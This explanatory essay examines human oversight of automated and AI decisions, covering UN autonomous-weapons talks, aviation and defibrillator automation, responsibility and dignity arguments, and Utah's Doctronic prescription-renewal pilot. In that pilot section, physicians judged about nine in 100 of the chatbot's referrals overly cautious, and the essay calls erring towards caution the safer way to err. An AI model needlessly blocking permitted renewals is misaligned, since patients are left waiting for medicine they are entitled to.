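Governments have discussed new rules for autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that at the March 2026 session, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

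The United States argues that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters and that no single standard could suit every weapon. A system that shoots down drones over a ship needs less human input than one that circles above a city looking for targets. This is a good argument against requiring a person to approve every shot, but a weaker one against requiring evidence that a person can understand and stop a given weapon under the conditions in which the military will use it. The Lieber Institute article points out that, in the officers' accounts of Lavender, human oversight became nominal once there were too many targets. It suggests minimum review procedures and stricter controls for the most dangerous functions.

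The expert group met again in September, ahead of a conference of the treaty's members in November 2026. The forum works by consensus, so any state can block binding rules. A separate UN discussion covers military AI more broadly. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for that discussion, deals with decisions about whom to target and how to weigh civilian harm, which an agreement limited to autonomous weapons could miss.

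The United States and China have found it easier to agree on nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The statement is political, includes no means of verification, and covers only the decision itself. A leader could have full control and still act on a false warning from a machine, the danger Petrov's superiors faced in 1983.

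### Whether a supplier can insist on a human decision

A company that supplies AI to the military might also try to set limits through its contract. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute article reports that the Pentagon rejected further restrictions in the contract and insisted on "any lawful use". An agreement with OpenAI instead referred to the government's existing policy requirements on human control. A contract that relies on those requirements does not ensure that a human approves each strike, because they do not include such approval.

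Trump's June memorandum limits suppliers further by directing agencies to ensure that no company can disable or modify an AI system the military depends on without prior approval, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). There is a reasonable case for this, since a commander can't plan an operation around software that its maker might switch off, and voters did not elect the maker. But it leaves the government to decide when a weapon needs a human decision, under a directive the government can rewrite. Suppliers still influence what happens. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics, told Small Wars Journal that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions determine the outcome.

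### Can people do what the rules require?

The main texts differ in what a person must be able to do and in whether anyone has to look beyond the system:

| Rule | What people must be able to do, or must do | Evidence from outside the system |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for medical software | Review the basis of a recommendation | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Understand, interpret, override and stop the system | Generally not required |
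| US Directive 3000.09 | Exercise "appropriate" judgment over the use of force | Not specified |
| Law of armed conflict | Verify that the target is not civilian | Required as far as feasible, if the system's data can't settle the matter |

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, Oliverio reports. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or a company that makes targeting software, so members did not hear from the people best placed to describe how approval works in practice.

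Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, made a more general version of this criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. Studies show that people often fail to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, and frequently override it when it is right. Green argues that oversight rules therefore fail to protect anyone and also do harm, because they make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and, when it fails, shift the blame from the officials who chose it to the person who was supposed to catch the error.

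The experiments on clinicians support much of this, but "lack" is too general, because people's ability to oversee a system depends on the evidence they have, the time they have to use it and the kind of error. Physicians using CORA, for example, resisted wrong advice much better when they found no passage that supported it. Green also studied government algorithms, such as those used in courts and welfare offices, where the person making a decision may never learn whether it was right, whereas doctors often do, though sometimes too late to help the patient.

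The main reply to Green is that authorities can test whether people meet these duties and penalise organisations that ignore the results. Airport security software already inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, tells the screener afterwards, and records how many she missed. A hospital could run a similar test in a simulator, using false sepsis alerts and sepsis cases that trigger no alert. It would need many of these planted errors to measure doctors' performance precisely. If doctors caught 16 of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. If they caught 160 of 200, the range would narrow to about 74 to 85 percent.

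Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and companies that breach the Act's high-risk duties will face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of weapons. But neither text states how many wrong recommendations a person has to catch, so an organisation could show that it had trained its staff and installed an override button without showing that either worked.

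Green's proposal is close to this reply. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and let the public review their case before they adopt the algorithm. The two positions still differ on what should happen when people fail the test. Someone who trusts oversight rules would give staff more time or a better display and test them again. Green would not let the agency count on human oversight as a safeguard until it had passed the test, even if that meant giving up the software.

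Either approach needs an authority that can see the test results. A medical regulator can demand them before hospitals use a sepsis alert. For targeting software, the military usually writes the test, runs it and decides whether to publish the results.

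## Should a person always have the last word?

A few machines have done so well in tests that people let them make life-or-death decisions, or have orders to obey them.

### Machines that already decide

Many railway stations and gyms have an automated external defibrillator for use on someone in cardiac arrest. A bystander sticks two pads to the person's chest, and the device records the heart's electrical activity for several seconds. Its software then classifies the rhythm from features such as the speed and shape of the waves. A shock can help if the heart is quivering chaotically or beating far too fast to pump blood, but it can't restart a heart with no electrical activity. If the software detects a rhythm that a shock could help, the device charges. Most models then instruct the bystander to press a button, which otherwise does nothing, while fully automatic ones deliver the shock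 after a warning.

With the common kind of defibrillator, a shock needs both the device and the bystander. The bystander also checks something the device can't reliably measure, because she is told to attach it only to someone who is unresponsive and not breathing normally. The American Heart Association's 1997 performance goals call for these devices to detect more than 90 percent of cases of the main treatable rhythm and to withhold the shock for more than 99 percent of normal rhythms. Without treatment, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10 percent a minute, so there is no time to consult a cardiologist.

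In 2014, the US Air Force introduced an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter. It uses the aircraft's predicted path and a stored map of the terrain to check constantly whether an emergency recovery (roll upright, then pull up hard) would still clear the ground. It takes control only when the recovery can't wait any longer, by which time an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. The pilot can override it. Its engineers ranked "do no harm" and "do not impede" the pilot above avoiding collisions, because pilots would have switched off a system that kept interrupting their low flying.

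In 2016, a trainee pilot blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived towards the desert. The jet's automatic ground-collision avoidance system pulled it up as he was coming round. He would have died if the system had needed his approval. His power to veto it did him no harm while he was unconscious, because the system could act unless he stopped it.

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will reach its closest point. If a collision is perhaps half a minute away or less, a recorded voice orders the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange signals so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

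On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss air traffic controller noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the planes' automatic collision avoidance system, TCAS, ordered the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The controller didn't know about these orders and repeated his own. The Russian crew obeyed him, the cargo crew obeyed TCAS, and the two descending aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

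Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in much the same way the year before, and the rules in 2002 did not make clear which instruction took priority. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

None of these systems explains its actions, and an explanation probably would not have helped at Überlingen. The Russian crew most needed to know that another crew was carrying out the other half of the same plan. A pilot who relies on her own judgment at that point may assess her own aircraft's situation correctly and still collide with the other aircraft.

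The three systems have a narrow task, a reliability that engineers can measure and no time for discussion. Everyone affected also shares the same goal, that the patient lives or the aircraft does not crash. A Patriot battery has just as little time, but the people it fires at do not share its goal. Its mistakes also do far more harm, since an unnecessary pull-up delays a pilot by a few seconds while an unnecessary missile killed the crew of the Tornado. A lack of time alone therefore does not justify taking the decision away from a person.

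### Someone must answer for a death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument from responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks whom we could fairly blame. The programmers may have warned that it could make such mistakes, and they can't predict everything a system that learns will do. The commander who sent it did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong.

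In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) describes accepting that responsibility. In 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, twenty hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Software can't accept responsibility in this way, stand trial or apologise to the wounded.

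But a person who is put in a position to take the blame doesn't necessarily deserve it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is an operator who protects a technology and the organisation behind it by taking the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the confused pilots had to fly by hand, which they had rarely done at that altitude. The officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand after Patriot destroyed the F/A-18 was in a similar position.

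The controller at Überlingen was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled part of his warning equipment. In 2004, a man whose wife and children had died in the collision killed the controller. Three years later, a Swiss court convicted four managers at the controller's company. Much of the responsibility for the accident lay with people who were not in the control room.

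Elish's objection defeats the idea that a signature is enough, but Sparrow was asking for someone whom we could *fairly* hold responsible. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven try to define what that requires in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
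- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and understands that she is responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to press a button. The F-16's system seems to meet both, because it responds to the terrain and to the pilot's attempts to recover, and the engineers and commanders who approved it knew from tests how it would behave. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, the process failed the tracking condition every time it kept a man on the list because a militant had given him a phone. The officer who listened for a male voice could not have known about the phone. But the commanders who lowered the threshold knew that doing so would add weaker matches, so on this account they understood enough to be responsible for the result, even though someone else approved each name.

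A weakness of the account is that it doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. A commander who has read a one-page summary of a weapon's error rate could claim to meet the tracing condition, just as almost any procedure could be said to include "appropriate" human judgment.

### What the person knows that the system does not

Ramos's main argument is that "AI computes; it does not judge." A child crouching in a ruined street could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers use context and behaviour to work out which, while software compares patterns of pixels with those it has learned. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude, where there is less for them to misidentify.

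Ramos's examples don't support his distinction between airspace and streets very well. The Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft in the kind of structured airspace that he considers easier. In his own story, human judgment failed even though the information was good, the soldiers were experienced and every source agreed. He acknowledges this openly, and thinks AI that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He objects only to letting it make the decision. Tests will have to settle whether software can ever judge what is happening on a street as well as a soldier can.

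Another form of the argument is that a person may have a fact that nobody gave the system, however clever the software is. Drug Topics (2026) quotes an example about lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more of it, but an AI on a website can't. The doctor in the first section could also get information that the AI lacked, provided that she had time to open the other screen.

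Even without extra facts, a person may help because people and machines tend to make different mistakes. If a system misses one dangerous dose in ten and a reviewer also misses one in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one in a hundred gets past both. The trouble is that reviewers reject good advice as well. Suppose that software recommends 1,000 doses, of which 20 are wrong, and that a reviewer catches half of the wrong ones but also rejects 5 percent of the 980 right ones. If she replaces each rejected right dose with a wrong one, and corrects each wrong dose that she catches, the errors are:

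**10 missed + 49 introduced = 59**

The software alone would have made 20 errors, so giving the reviewer the power to overrule it triples the total. If each rejection instead leads to a phone call that always settles the right dose, the same reviewer, with the same skill, halves the software's errors. Only the 10 she missed remain, though this takes 59 calls. The trials in which AI alone scored as well as physicians with AI are a reason to take the increase in errors from overruling seriously.

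### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London challenges the demand for explanations in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Like Afroogh and colleagues, who cite acetaminophen, he points to drugs such as aspirin and lithium that doctors used for decades without knowing how they worked. He sees no reason to hold software to a higher standard. If we prefer a less accurate system because we can follow its reasoning, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have tests they don't need.

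Medical history gives him a good deal of support, because patients have also died from treatments backed by persuasive explanations. Doctors once gave flecainide to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular beats, which were known to precede sudden death. The drug did suppress them, but in a large trial reported in 1989, patients who took it or a similar drug were more likely to die than those who took a placebo.

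Unlike a trial of aspirin, however, which tests what happens when patients take the drug, a test of an AI's accuracy doesn't measure what happens when doctors use it. They may ignore the AI when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. Buijsman (2026) bases his reply to London on this point in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, arguing that accurate but opaque advice can fail to improve the final decision, or even make it worse.

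His most striking evidence is a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters whose AI was right 85 percent of the time made worse decisions than those whose AI was right 75 percent of the time. They also spent less time and clicked on less information, which suggests they had stopped checking. Telling people how accurate the AI is doesn't solve the problem either. Buijsman cites Yin and colleagues, whose participants agreed with a model 81 percent of the time when told it was 95 percent accurate, and 75 percent of the time when told it was 60 percent accurate.

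Another of his examples is less convincing. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55.5 percent of the time without AI and 53.9 percent with it, although the AI was 86 percent accurate. When they disagreed with it, they kept their own answer 72 percent of the time. But if they had changed their minds equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, their accuracy should have risen by more than eight points:

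**0.28 × (86 − 55.5) = 8.5**

Either people changed their minds mostly when the AI was wrong, or the AI was less accurate on the reviews in the experiment than it is in general. In the second case, the result is poor evidence about accurate advice.

It is also uncertain whether explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman cites an experiment by Spatola in which people solved puzzles with a chatbot. Those who received only answers relied on it more than those who also received explanations, and they kept relying on it when its answers got worse. But he acknowledges that the most common kinds of explanation, such as lists of important features, have made little or no difference in other studies. He suggests that those explanations did not give people real understanding. That may be true, but if he can say this about every explanation that fails, no experiment could count against his view.

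The recruiters' results could also be used to argue for taking people out of the decision, which Buijsman wouldn't welcome. If a person makes an accurate system's decisions worse, she could be removed instead of having the system explained to her. He accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, outcomes alone give no reason to reject it. His remaining reasons concern the people affected by a decision, who need to know the grounds for it to challenge a mistake or plan their lives around it. These reasons are strong for someone refused a treatment but weak for someone in cardiac arrest.

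He proposes that software help people in ways that leave them able to explain a decision without referring to the software's output, rather than give them a finished decision to check. In the blood thinner case, the software could fetch the patient's newest kidney result and leave the dose to the doctor. She could then explain the dose to the patient or a colleague, even if nobody could explain how the software searched the records.

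### Dignity and the power to refuse

Unlike the arguments so far, the argument from dignity would keep most of its force even if machines made fewer mistakes than people. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report on autonomous weapons that someone who kills another person ought at least to recognise him as a person and consider whether he has to die. In his view, a machine can do neither, so it treats him as an object to be processed, even when it has identified him correctly. Ramos similarly complains that computers strip their targets of distinguishing features.

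A sceptic can reply that soldiers have never shown such consideration for the people they kill. An artillery crew seldom sees its victims, and a civilian would surely rather be spared by an accurate machine than die with dignity through a soldier's error. This shows that dignity can't be the only consideration, but it can still matter. If the argument from dignity is sound, much of what people already do is also wrong, including approving a man's death after checking only that his voice is male. Dignity requires attention to the person about to die, which adding a human approver doesn't guarantee.

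The argument hardly applies to a defibrillator, since saving a dying man doesn't treat him as an object. It may apply outside war when software denies someone a scarce treatment, because that person too might want a human being to have considered his case.

People can also refuse an order because it is wrong, which is different from questioning whether a warning is true, as Petrov, the usual example, did. In 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson came upon US soldiers massacring villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. He landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and had the villagers flown to safety. A leader who needs thousands of people to carry out a crime risks some of them acting as Thompson did, but a leader with enough autonomous weapons needs only a few people who will obey.

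Soldiers can refuse to commit a crime, which is a serious reason to keep people involved in killing even if they refuse only rarely and lower accuracy a little. Most of the soldiers at My Lai did not refuse, and fear and anger drive many atrocities that a machine would have no motive to commit. Engineers can also build refusal into a machine, as they did with a defibrillator that won't shock a normal heartbeat. But a government that wants to commit a crime may also control the software and have that restriction removed, and it has no similar way to make every soldier obey.

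### Three claims about human authority

People who defend human final authority often run three claims together:

1. A person should decide each case.
2. A person should be able to stop the system.
3. People should set the system's limits and answer for what it does.

Someone can accept the third and reject the first. The systems described in this section, and Lavender as the officers described it, combine them differently:

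| System | Does a person decide each case? | Can a person stop it? | Who sets the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic defibrillator | Partly, since a shock needs both | Yes, by not pressing the button | Makers and regulators |
| F-16 ground-collision system | No | Yes, if the pilot is conscious | Engineers and the Air Force |
| Airliner collision advisories | No, the crew must obey | Only if obeying would endanger the aircraft | Aviation authorities |
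| Lavender, in the officers' account | Formally, yes | Yes, but with little evidence for doing so | Commanders |

Lavender is the only one of the four in which a person formally decided every case alone, and it also has the weakest human control. The arguments for human authority support different claims in the list. Sparrow's demand for someone to blame mostly supports the third, and supports the first only when the person deciding has enough control to deserve the blame. Local knowledge is a reason to let a person decide when the system lacks important facts, though a good way to report those facts might be enough. The claim that people and machines make different errors could support any arrangement, depending on test results. Only the argument from dignity supports having a person decide each case whatever the error rate, and it applies mainly to killing. The value of refusal supports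 giving people the power to stop, and having enough people to use it.

Stopping can cause harm, even though the second claim sounds the safest. A crew that ignores a collision advisory can cause the collision, because the other crew is relying on them to follow it. A stop button is most useful when pausing leaves everyone in a tolerable position and the person has time to notice a reason to press it.

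The third claim has the fewest exceptions. The case for defibrillators and collision advisories doesn't require letting the machines choose their own tasks or excusing the people who deploy them.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing how far medicine can go without a doctor deciding each case. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot on 6 January in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). A chatbot from Doctronic renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. It can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

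*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how an AI system handles prescription renewals. The patient proves her identity and answers questions about her prescriptions and medical history, and the system looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it can renew the drug and send the order to a pharmacy. If it does find one, it passes her to one of the company's doctors.

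The pilot has three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the AI sends renewals directly and the company reviews 10 percent of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The third relies on random samples.

State officials did not consult Utah's medical board first. Alan Smith, a family physician who heads the board, told Perrone that it learned of the programme from the news. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, warning that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Smith pointed out that the programme's list of about 190 drugs includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer.

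His example also shows a limit of the first phase, because a physician who reviews what the chatbot collected will know about the ulcer only if the patient mentioned it. She has final authority but lacks the local knowledge that is supposed to make that authority valuable. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, and compared the pilot with the information doctors ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is right, because a busy clinic may also renew a drug without seeing the patient. Slides from the same office list better use of health records among the improvements to the pilot.

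Fierce Healthcare gives the results of the first five months. For every 100 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| The AI's recommendation | Requests | The reviewing physician's view |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72 | Agreed with 66, wanted more information on 6 |
| Pass to a doctor | 28 | Agreed with 19, thought 9 overly cautious |

A second physician then reviewed the renewals on which the first had wanted more information. In 97 percent of all recommended renewals, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This method favors the system, because nobody sought a second opinion on renewals the first physician had agreed with, so the second review could only raise the figure. The sample was also small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic. The state has since started an independent review.

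The results suggest that the system errs towards caution, which is the safer way for a new system to err. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare patients some unnecessary delays, but it would also lower a safety threshold, and the results so far would not show how safe the new setting was.

Agreement between the AI and physicians is also a weak test for rare dangers. The state first planned to let Doctronic leave the first phase after 250 renewals in total. It now requires 250 in each group of drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is a real improvement, but suppose that one renewal in 1,000 in some group would seriously harm the patient. The chance that 250 renewals would include no such case is:

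**0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78**

So a dangerous fault could easily go unseen. The required rate of agreement matters too. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a second company, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, to reach more than 98 percent agreement over its first 250 requests. Doctronic's early results would not have met that standard.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. The benefit could be substantial, since people who run out of a medicine may stop taking it. The state has removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, the heart drug from the 1989 trial.

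Seven months in, Doctronic was still in the first phase, so a physician was approving every renewal. Its initial term was due to end in October 2026. The state office can grant up to two one-year extensions and must approve any move to the second phase.

That move would test the argument about responsibility. Every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, who approves it either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the system. In the second phase, most renewals would go out under the name of a physician who had never seen them. She has real control if she can change the protocol, remove a drug or halt the system, but if the company employs her only for her licence, she is in Elish's crumple zone. Utah requires companies to insure themselves against mistakes and forbids broad disclaimers of liability, which should spare her some of the cost. But the courts have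 not yet worked out who is liable for an AI's errors, as Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, explains in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

Federal law is another uncertainty. Utah can waive its own rules but not the FDA's, and the FDA told Perrone that it had not authorised any AI chatbot. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for authorisation. The exemption for decision support covers advice to a health professional who can review the basis for it, so it would be hard to apply to software that sends a renewal straight to a pharmacy.

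Mello also warned that approval for one use of AI can quickly lead to much wider use. Utah has since authorised a system that starts treatment instead of renewing it. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot, in which Nolla Health offers creams and gels to adults with acne. The software can prescribe only treatments approved in advance, and it excludes severe cases. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. The pilot is due to run until 5 October 2027.

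Acne is a sensible place to try this, because a poor choice of cream usually does little harm and the patient can stop using it. But good results with acne would be weak evidence that software should renew a blood thinner without a doctor, because a review the next day may come too late for a patient who is already bleeding.
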